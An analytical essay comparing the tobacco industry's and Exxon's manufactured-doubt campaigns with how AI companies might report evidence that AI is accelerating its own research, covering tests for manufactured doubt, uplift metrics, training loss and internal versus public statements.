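# Tobacco and fossil-fuel doubt campaigns as precedents for how AI companies treat evidence of accelerating progress

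## What manufactured doubt is, and what would show that AI is speeding up its own development

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker than that party has reason to believe it is. In the best-known case, cigarette companies paid for research and advocacy denying that smoking causes lung cancer, from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s. Coal and oil interests later did much the same with climate change. Some commentators now ask whether AI companies will similarly play down evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The comparison is awkward because an AI company can gain a great deal by telling investors that its models are improving fast, whereas no cigarette maker gained by telling investors that cigarettes cause cancer.

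The usual account of the earlier campaigns is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Oreskes and Conway. *Merchants of Doubt* describes a loose group of senior scientists, with ties to politics and industry, who disputed one well-established finding after another over four decades. The same people who called the science of global warming unsettled had also disputed the evidence tying smoking to lung cancer, coal smoke to acid rain, and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) to the ozone hole. Oreskes and Conway call this method the "Tobacco Strategy" in their introduction, and they draw on millions of pages of documents released during lawsuits against tobacco companies.

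*Merchants of Doubt* argues that money was only part of the motive. The physicists at the centre of the book, including Fred Seitz and Fred Singer, were fierce anti-communists who saw regulation as a step towards socialism. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann objected that the book is too black-and-white and assumes policy would have followed the science if nobody had cast doubt on it. That is a fair complaint about how much the campaigns achieved, but it does not undermine the documents showing what the campaigners did.

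*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming, together with scientists close to it. It identifies 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable people to their side, misrepresented data, used hyperbolic or absolutist language, and worked to influence government agencies or laws. The paper treats those five tactics together as the best sign that an industry is manufacturing doubt.

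Goldberg and Vandenberg chose cases that other researchers had already documented well, and they never ran the checklist on an honest industry, so nobody knows how many of the 28 tactics an honest industry would use. Nearly every large industry recruits respected supporters and courts officials. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that some of the tactics have legitimate uses and that the 28 should not carry equal weight. Suppressing incriminating information, which four of the five groups did, counts for more than hosting a one-sided conference.

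### Dissent, lobbying and hype

Science needs people who disagree with the consensus, and some of them turn out to be right. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) proposed four conditions that are together enough to make dissent harmful: wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, it reduces producers' risk by increasing the public's, and the producers and the public are largely different people. The tobacco industry's dissent meets all four. Denial that HIV causes AIDS does not, because it hurts the companies that sell the treatments, but it still led to hundreds of thousands of deaths in South Africa.

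The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject the simpler rule of distrusting anyone with money at stake, as Furman explains in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of their book of the same name. A rule that silenced the tobacco scientists for their funding would also silence Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the UN's climate science panel and had investments in alternative energy. Bad faith is no easier to use as a rule, because scientists do research for many reasons and outsiders can rarely tell which one applies.

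Ordinary lobbying is a dispute about what to do, which can be entirely separate from any dispute about the evidence. In an example from Furman's review, the US Food and Drug Administration found an emergency contraceptive safe and effective for females of all ages, but policymakers barred its sale without a prescription to those under seventeen until the courts overturned the decision. Supporters of the restriction could accept every study. Similarly, an AI company that openly grants that its models speed up research, but argues that a proposed law would cost too much, is lobbying without manufacturing doubt.

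Hype does the opposite of manufactured doubt by making the evidence of a product's abilities look stronger than the company has reason to believe it is. Theranos, the blood-testing start-up that faked its technology, is an extreme case. Hype can be just as dishonest, and AI companies are at least as likely to be tempted by it.

### Three tests

Motive proves little, so it makes more sense to test conduct. The most direct test is whether a company's private knowledge contradicts its public statements. In 1953, the cigarette companies met to plan a common response to the cancer studies. Some years later, an executive wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product", and explained that doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The executive would not have called the evidence a body of fact if he or she had been unsure about it. This test requires documents,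 and Goldberg and Vandenberg say that legal discovery, in which courts force the parties to a lawsuit to hand over their files, was essential to all five of their cases. The documents also need careful reading, because one worried employee's email is not the considered view of a company.

Hidden sponsorship is a second sign. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, an article on the tobacco industry's influence on policy, repeats the suggestion that Coca-Cola funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who promoted the unsupported view that exercise matters more than diet for a healthy weight. The test is whether readers of the group's work could see who was paying. A company that funds research under its own name passes, however convenient the results. The test therefore misses distraction research that a company funds openly. Such research is sound, but the company funds it because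 it points to causes of harm other than the company's product.

The remaining test is whether a company holds only one side to a demanding standard of proof. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, gives the example of corn modified to produce a toxin against rootworms. In a 2001 experiment by an industry researcher, almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days, so no result from day eight could count against the corn, and concluded that it was safe for ladybugs.

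Miller also describes how far scientists can reasonably differ on the strength of evidence they require. They conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. They could reasonably have chosen 4.6 or 6 percent, and might relax the threshold to 7 percent when public health is at stake, but a threshold of 45 percent would be useless. A company can therefore reasonably ask for strong evidence. Its standard becomes a problem if it would have accepted equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, or if no obtainable evidence would meet it. Etzel, Grandjean and Ozonoff (2021) complain in *Environmental epidemiology in a crossfire* that critics in their field do something similar when they dwell on the weaknesses of studies to explain away the findings.

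Of the three tests, only the private-knowledge test directly checks whether doubt is manufactured. People often hold their opponents to a higher standard without knowing it.

### The terms of the AI debate

In AI, the disputed evidence concerns a feedback loop. Researchers improve AI systems by thinking of ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems now do part of this work. If they help to build better systems, and those systems help even more with the next round, progress could accelerate. In the strong form of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that a company could run many copies of an automated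 researcher at once, around the clock, for as long as it had the computing power. A shortage of computing power, or the difficulty of fitting AI into real work, could weaken the effect. Acceleration evidence is any data bearing on whether such a loop is under way.

Uplift means how much more a person or organisation gets done with AI than without it. The word has several definitions, which give very different numbers. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster, and coding takes up half of a researcher's week. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. In general, speeding up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* multiplies total output by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a formula known as Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast coding would only double this researcher's output. The company's overall research progress might rise by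 less again if finished code has to wait for computers to run it. An honest company could therefore report an uplift of 10, 1.8 or something lower, and readers would learn almost nothing from the figure unless they knew which definition the company had used.

The leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tracks and what it does when they appear. A framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers added safeguards or other duties. When a company releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report with the model's test results and the company's judgement of the risks.

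Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks it already has. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the relevant data, and judges whether the data meet it.

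### Who holds the evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it records | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores on fixed sets of tasks | Anyone can test a released model; for unreleased ones, the company and any evaluator it lets in |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | The company |
| Code and experiment counts | How much code AI writes, how many experiments it runs | The company |
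| Training loss | How well a model predicts text it has not seen | The company |
| Headcount and computing power | What the company spends its research effort on | The company, though outsiders can make estimates |

Benchmarks are the evidence that outsiders can check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares trend lines for four measures of AI ability. On three of them, progress has sped up relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onward. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These results are good evidence of faster progress but much weaker evidence that AI caused it, since human researchers could have invented reasoning models without AI's help.

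The companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, and that evidence is flawed. Staff can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Counts are more reliable, but they measure activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's merged code, but a company can merge a lot of code without learning much.

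Training loss is harder to inflate. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When companies report it, they often use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released Anthropic's curve in December 2026, acknowledges that companies rarely publish these numbers.

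More data may not settle the argument. In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed-door workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that levels off. Each camp could fit the other's evidence into its own view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp could see a deep limit on their intelligence, while the fast camp could see clumsy software that would soon be fixed. When AI took over more research tasks, the fast camp could see AI starting to speed up its own development, while the slow camp could reply that those were the easy tasks and that another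 obstacle lay ahead.

Data published since then are also open to other explanations. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that this came from ordinary human work rather than from AI speeding up research. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and then two years of work produced results all at once. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, but that OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when nobody credited AI coding agents. Perhaps Anthropic had reached the same training method later. Neither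 writer claims proof, but both explanations are reasonable.

This makes the one-sided-proof test hard to use on AI companies. If independent experts explain away awkward data in good faith, a company that explains it away may be acting in good faith too.

Outsiders, meanwhile, see what the companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues call these releases "patchy" because companies have little incentive to collect some of the data, the data can be commercially sensitive, and companies may share selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Selective sharing here means publicising only the genuine results that favour one side. Commercial secrecy is also a real motive. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he noted that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. So a missing number is not, on its own, a sign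 of manufactured doubt.

A company can also mislead with accurate numbers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 gained from a later stage of training that loss does not measure. A company could have published only the loss to make progress look slow, or only the scores to make it look fast. AI companies have reasons to do either, since customers and investors reward rapid progress but regulators may step in because of it. The question is whether they distort the evidence and, if so, whether they make the acceleration look larger or smaller than they believe it to be.

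## The tobacco industry and the evidence on smoking

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a review of the industry's dealings with science. By the end of 1953, newspapers were also reporting mouse experiments that supported the link. The evidence was strong, but scientists still disagreed about it. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the ruling against the companies in a federal racketeering case, Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew from 1953 but that there was no consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. Doubt was therefore much easier to defend in 1954 than in 1970, but the companies' public position barely changed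 in between.

### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and asked for a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", according to PBS's *A Council of War*. In a memo nine days later, the firm described the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health".

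John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The sugar industry had already tried something similar. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that it set up a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco companies' new research committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods the tobacco companies used. Hockett could have passed them on, although Hill had given his advice before Hockett arrived.

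On 4 January 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The text, held in the industry's document archive as *Jan. 4, 1954*, is mild. The companies acknowledged that "doctors of professional standing" had carried out the mouse experiments. They cited unnamed authorities for the view that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

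In the rest of the advertisement, the companies promised that their new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954), would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would lead the work, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in cigarettes. The magazine Time took these promises at face value and told its readers that the industry had organised "to nail down the facts".

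The companies may have believed some of it. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the cancer claims were unsubstantiated and expected science to refute them. But that year Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers on smoking and cancer. He concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that tobacco probably contained carcinogens, although the animal tests were inconclusive. One chemist's literature review does not establish what the chief executives thought, so the private-knowledge test gives no clear answer for January 1954, though it gives a much clearer one within ten years.

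### What the research committee paid for

Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist, became the committee's scientific head. In a 1955 television interview, Edward R. Murrow asked what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little replied that the committee would publish the finding "immediately and just as broadly as we could make it".

The committee was unlikely to face that situation. Little testified in 1960 that it had carried out no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. This was circular, since studying smoke was the obvious way to find out. He also refused to run animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals, and the committee paid for no epidemiology, the study of disease across populations. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building, according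 to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies chose the advisory board, whose original members included nobody known to favour the cancer hypothesis.

The money went mostly to research on the basic processes of disease. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003), arguing the government's side of the racketeering case, called this work "distant, if not completely irrelevant" to the risks of smoking. The scientists who received the grants largely agreed. In a 1989 survey, only one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. Most of those surveyed also believed that smoking caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The committee's grants gave these scientists other things to study, but evidently did not change their views on smoking.

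Other projects fit the definition of distraction research more exactly. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes projects on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets, all funded by the companies' law firms. Any of these factors might affect health, and each gave lawyers something other than cigarettes to blame. From 1966, lawyers also made many of the committee's funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the committee awarded at least $14.6 million for "special projects". Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that the companies had originally organised the committee "as a public relations effort". He added that by then they also used its research to find scientists and doctors who might testify for them in court or before legislators.

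### Why calling for research worked

In 1972, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobby group, described the industry's strategy over the previous two decades. It included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging research as the only way to settle the health question.

Each new study can count against a flat denial that cigarettes are harmful. A call for more research is much harder to refute, because every study leaves some questions open and few scientists will say that their field needs no more money. Funding research also brought the tobacco companies allies in universities and gave worried smokers a reason to wait for the results.

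Little wrote in 1957 that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges. He had ruled out animal experiments as a guide to people, so the only experiment left would have been to assign people to smoke for decades and count the cancers, which no ethical scientist would do. The companies were asking for evidence that nobody could obtain, a clear failure of the one-sided-proof test.

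Panzer thought the strategy had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public. He thought people needed "ready made credible alternatives" to keep doubting that smoking caused lung cancer. He suggested two: smokers might differ from non-smokers in ways that made them ill, or the illnesses might have many causes, with more to be found as science advanced.

### The 1969 memo

The line "Doubt is our product" comes from a nine-page proposal for cigarette advertising. The next sentence calls doubt "the means of establishing a controversy".

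The archive record places the proposal in the Brown & Williamson collection, under the number 690010951, which settles a disagreement among secondary accounts about which company wrote it. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reports that a neighbouring document in the archive is an order for the project from John W. Burgard, then the company's executive vice president of sales and public relations. SourceWatch guesses that Robert A. Pittman, a marketing supervisor, wrote the proposal, but this is unconfirmed. The company later developed advertisements for its Kool brand with added text about smoking and disease, and tested them on focus groups.

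The memo is excellent evidence that Brown & Williamson set out to create a controversy, but weaker evidence that the author privately accepted the science, and other documents are better on that point. The author's phrase "body of fact", for what the public had heard about smoking and disease, sounds like a confession when quoted alone. But the author put the phrase in quotation marks, and went on to say that a controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health". A list of objectives filed next to the proposal also calls the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction". The author may have been cynical, or may have believed that the industry was the victim of a smear.

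### Private and public statements

| Company | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | In 1962, the chemist Alan Rodgman called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | In 1963, the company told a schoolteacher that medical science "has been unable to establish" a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease |
| Philip Morris | In 1970, its research director wrote, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease | In 1971, its chairman said on television, "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" |
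| Lorillard | In 1978, one of its scientists wrote that the smoking habit "can never be safe" | In 1978, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute said that smoking "may be hazardous. And then it may not be" |

Scientists wrote all three private statements, and an executive could have honestly disagreed with them. Rodgman's 1962 report is also damaging as evidence that Reynolds withheld data. He noted that the company had left much of its data on cigarette smoke unpublished because the data were "concerned with carcinogenic or co-carcinogenic compounds or patentable material". Protecting a patent is a normal reason for secrecy, but Little had told Murrow that the industry would not withhold data on carcinogens.

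In July 1963, Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo on how to respond to the Surgeon General's forthcoming report. He listed lung cancer among the findings he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would announce, and then wrote, "We challenge those charges." But he thought the odds were "greatly against" the industry ever showing that smoke played no part in the disease, and he doubted that the companies could go on repeating Little's "not proven". Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* presents the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, which slightly overstates what he wrote.

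Yeaman wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the companies were therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". In public, the Tobacco Institute denied that smoking was addictive, as the U.S. Department of Justice set out in its filing.

Yeaman proposed that the industry pay for massive research into the causes of lung cancer and voluntarily print a warning on its packs. The warning would also have helped in court, since a smoker who had read it could hardly claim not to have known the risk. The companies did not adopt his proposal, and in 1965 Congress required a warning. In January 1964, soon after the Surgeon General's report came out, George Weissman of Philip Morris made a different suggestion. In a memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*, he wrote that the industry must soon offer smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale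 to continue smoking".

### Filters and "light" cigarettes

The filter was the industry's most profitable way of reassuring smokers. Yeaman imagined telling them about a "triple, or quadruple or quintuple filter" that removed whatever chemical was under suspicion and still delivered "a nice jolt of nicotine". He wondered what would then happen to Kent, a rival filtered brand.

Cigarette makers had hinted for years that their competitors' products were dangerous. Brown & Williamson advertised Raleigh in 1946 with the line "No other leading cigarette is safer to smoke!" In 1953, one company's research director was delighted at the prospect of launching the first "cancer-free cigarette" and at what it could do to the competition. A single company could gain from smokers' fear if they switched brands instead of quitting, but the companies as a group could not admit that the fear had any basis.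 So they sold filters and low-tar brands to people who worried about cancer while telling them that nobody had shown any reason to worry.

The reassurance that "light" cigarettes offered was mostly false. These cigarettes have tiny holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke, so a standard test finds less tar in each puff. But people puff harder than the test does, smoke more of each cigarette, cover the holes with their fingers, or get through more cigarettes in a day. Milder smoke is also easier to draw deep into the lungs. Smokers who switched to a light brand to protect their health could end up with little or no benefit.

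Bero describes how tobacco companies, through a joint research centre, gathered the evidence for the international standards on measuring tar and nicotine and proposed the standards that were eventually adopted. The industry also studied smokers' attitudes, and a 1959 poll for Philip Morris found surprisingly little concern about health. The concern it did find centred on sore throats and a search for mildness, which the pollsters called a major asset of filters. In 2006 a US federal judge concluded that the companies had misrepresented low-tar brands to keep people from giving up smoking, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

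### Second-hand smoke

In the 1970s, the industry began to worry about passive smoking. The pollster Roper told the Tobacco Institute in 1978 that concern over it was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. One could argue that smokers had accepted a risk, but not that their children and colleagues had. Restrictions also hurt sales directly, since smokers whose workplaces ban smoking cut their daily consumption by more than 20 percent. Roper advised the industry to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless.

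In 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, but the effect was far smaller than that of smoking and so harder to measure. In *Passive smoking*, Peto and Doll (1986) discuss a British study that put the risk for non-smokers married to smokers at about 1.1 times the normal risk. The study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer, so the true figure could have been anywhere from half the normal risk to 2.4 times it. *The Times* reported the study under a headline announcing "no significant danger" and gave the number of people in it as over 12,000. Within three days, the British industry's Tobacco Advisory Council began to exploit the mistake.

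The uncertainty about second-hand smoke did shrink. The Surgeon General and the US National Academy of Sciences both concluded in 1986 that it caused disease. A large European study published in 1998 found a 16 percent higher risk of lung cancer among non-smokers whose spouses smoked. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) pooled the conclusions of 16 meta-analyses and found a significantly higher risk for 11 of the 25 health problems they covered, but no significant link for eight others.

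The companies wanted the controversy to continue whatever the research found. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan to recruit teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". In the same year, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard set up the Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero reports that from 1989 to 1993 the center awarded $11.2 million to projects that scientists had reviewed, and 70 percent of those projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives chose the recipients of another $4 million. Almost two-thirds of the projects they picked were about second-hand smoke, and most measured how much of it people breathed in, not whether it made them ill.

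Tobacco companies could design a study to make exposure to secondhand smoke look small. R.J. Reynolds originated and largely controlled the "16 Cities Study", according to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. The study combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that did not. The industry could then cite the low combined figure as evidence that offices needed no restrictions.

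Even when a paper named its funders, readers could not always tell who had run the study. Tobacco companies tried to discredit Hirayama's result by paying for another study of Japanese couples. They wanted to show that some of the "non-smoking" wives in his study secretly smoked, which could have created a false link between their husbands' smoking and the wives' cancers. A law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the published paper had one author, an industry consultant, and acknowledged only "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, later reported that the paper had left out data that did not support its argument, and that the full data changed its conclusion.

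### The Environmental Protection Agency and "sound science"

In 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Tobacco companies objected to the agency's choice of studies, its statistics and the studies themselves. Bero, a critic of the industry, accepts that some of these objections were valid and that the agency improved its report because of them. The companies then sued, and in 1998 a federal judge threw out the assessment on procedural grounds.

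Philip Morris also tried to change what would count as evidence in future. It paid public relations firms to help create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, designed to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers. The company hoped the coalition would seem independent when it rejected the evidence on second-hand smoke, according to a document analysis summarised by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001).

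In Europe, Philip Morris promoted a set of rules called "good epidemiological practice", which the chemical industry had first drafted. Much of this was presumably unobjectionable, but in its version, Philip Morris told policymakers to disregard any relative risk below 2.0, meaning any hazard that did not at least double the chance of disease. Weak associations deserve suspicion because a small bias can produce them, but a fixed cut-off excludes them no matter how large or careful the study is. It would have excluded the 16 percent increase in the European study, which is a relative risk of 1.16. A risk of that size still causes many deaths when millions of people are exposed to it.

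The European Union had not adopted the rules by late 2000. The industry had more success in the United States, where a 1998 law let the public request the data behind federally funded studies and the Data Quality Act of 2000 set standards for the information that agencies release. Data sharing is a good principle because it helps other scientists, but these laws applied to research the government had paid for and not to the companies' own.

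### Who wrote the reviews

Officials and doctors rarely read every study on a subject and rely instead on review articles, so reviews are a good place to look for the industry's influence. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, searched two medical databases and a collection of conference papers and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. They recorded each review's conclusion, quality, topic and year, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

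Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of those. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that these 29 were 94 percent of all the reviews by such authors, which implies a total of 31. Of the remaining 75 reviews, by authors without industry ties, 10 (13 percent) found no harm.

| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm or did not rule it out | Total |
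|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without industry ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds of a "no harm" verdict were therefore 29 to 2 for reviews by industry-linked authors and 10 to 65 for the other reviews, a ratio of about 94. After adjusting for the reviews' other characteristics, Barnes and Bero arrived at 88.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is so wide because only two reviews by industry-linked authors concluded otherwise. Industry-linked authors were about seven times as likely as the others to find no harm (94 percent against 13), not 88 times as likely, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

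No other characteristic of the reviews, including their quality, predicted their conclusions. Readers could not have identified the industry's reviews by looking for bad ones, and three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. The study cannshow whether the money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, industry money had added many reviews from one side to the literature, so the distinction would have made little difference to an official trying to judge the balance of expert opinion.

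### How much delay the campaign caused

It is hard to say how many years the industry's campaign delayed public acceptance that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92 percent. A study for R.J. Reynolds in 1970 found that 68 percent of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or did not know. Opinion clearly moved slowly, but we can't know how quickly it would have moved without the campaign. Smokers also had their own reasons to hope for the best. Many thought they would quit before they fell ill, though nicotine made quitting difficult.

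Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles about research on passive smoking, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, 62 percent concluded that the research was controversial. Yet only 15 of the 121 studies they cited came from the tobacco industry. Reporters may have presented the research as controversial because of what industry spokespeople, whom newspapers often quoted, told them, or because they habitually gave both sides.

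Public bodies were also slow to act. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition on the legacy of the 1964 report, blames governments, universities, foundations and health charities for preferring endless research to action. It also traces that preference to the industry's 1954 strategy, which makes the blame difficult to divide. Officials' wishful thinking added to the delay. The US National Cancer Institute, for example, invited tobacco companies to help plan a less hazardous cigarette because it believed they wanted to sell one.

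When sick smokers later sued, the companies argued that "everyone knew but no one had proof", as the historian Robert Proctor puts it in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). If everyone had known, the companies would have fooled nobody, and smokers would have only themselves to blame. The 1970 survey for R.J. Reynolds is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone knew.

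Delay is easier to measure for a single decision. Landman and Glantz (2009) estimate that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy, a mixture of political pressure and administrative obstruction, delayed the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years. The EPA may have spent some of that time on corrections that improved the report. The industry's lawsuit then left the finding's legal standing in doubt until 2002, ten years after the agency published it.

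## The oil and coal industries and the evidence on climate change

The tobacco companies avoided most of the research that could have incriminated them, but Exxon paid for such research on climate change. In the late 1970s it began a climate programme whose scientists briefed senior managers, built models with academics and published in journals. In a 1980 communications plan, quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Exxon explained that the research mattered to the company because future decisions to control carbon dioxide "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

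Others knew about global warming before Exxon did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) traces awareness of it to the 1950s in the American oil industry, the 1960s in the coal industry and the 1980s at Shell. Exxon's forecasts are better evidence than a general warning in a company's files because researchers can check their numbers.

### Exxon's projections

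Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Seven of the twelve documents were internal memos and five were published papers. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, nearly always with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

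A projection counted as accurate if its warming trend did not differ significantly from the trend later observed. By this measure, 10 of the 16 were accurate. Some graphs showed several projections for different levels of emissions, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12.

A forecaster can get the physics right and still miss because emissions rise faster or slower than expected. To allow for this, Supran and colleagues also calculated 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*, where Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in trapped energy, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, so the formula gives the warming a doubling would cause. On this measure, 12 of the 16 forecasts were accurate. The paper's headline range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these different ways of counting.

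The paper also gives each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast of no change. If the world warms by 1°C, a projection of 0.8°C has a fifth of the no-change forecast's error and scores 80 percent. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent. The earliest, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and did worse than the no-change forecast. A separate group of 18 academic and government projections averaged 69 percent.

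Exxon's forecasts scored about as well as everyone else's, and its scientists published some of them, so the evidence does not support the claim that the company kept the best forecasts to itself. A climate scientist in 1985 could build a similar model from public physics without seeing an Exxon memo. Outsiders cannot reconstruct an AI company's staff surveys or experiment records, so an AI company that hid its evidence could leave the public much less informed than Exxon left it.

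### What Exxon said in public

Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known how accurate the forecasts would turn out to be, so it is fairer to judge the company by whether its public statements matched what its scientists were telling it at the time.

| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence | From 1977 to 2003, the margin of error on their projections excluded zero human-caused warming | In 2000, that science was "not now able to confirm" significant warming from fossil fuels |
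| When people could detect it | In reports from 1979 to 1985, around the year 2000, give or take five years | In 2004, that uncertainties still limited "objective, quantitative determinations regarding the human role" |
| Climate models | In 1982, a projection that implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450 | In 2015, about the same two levels, that "the models simply are not that good" |
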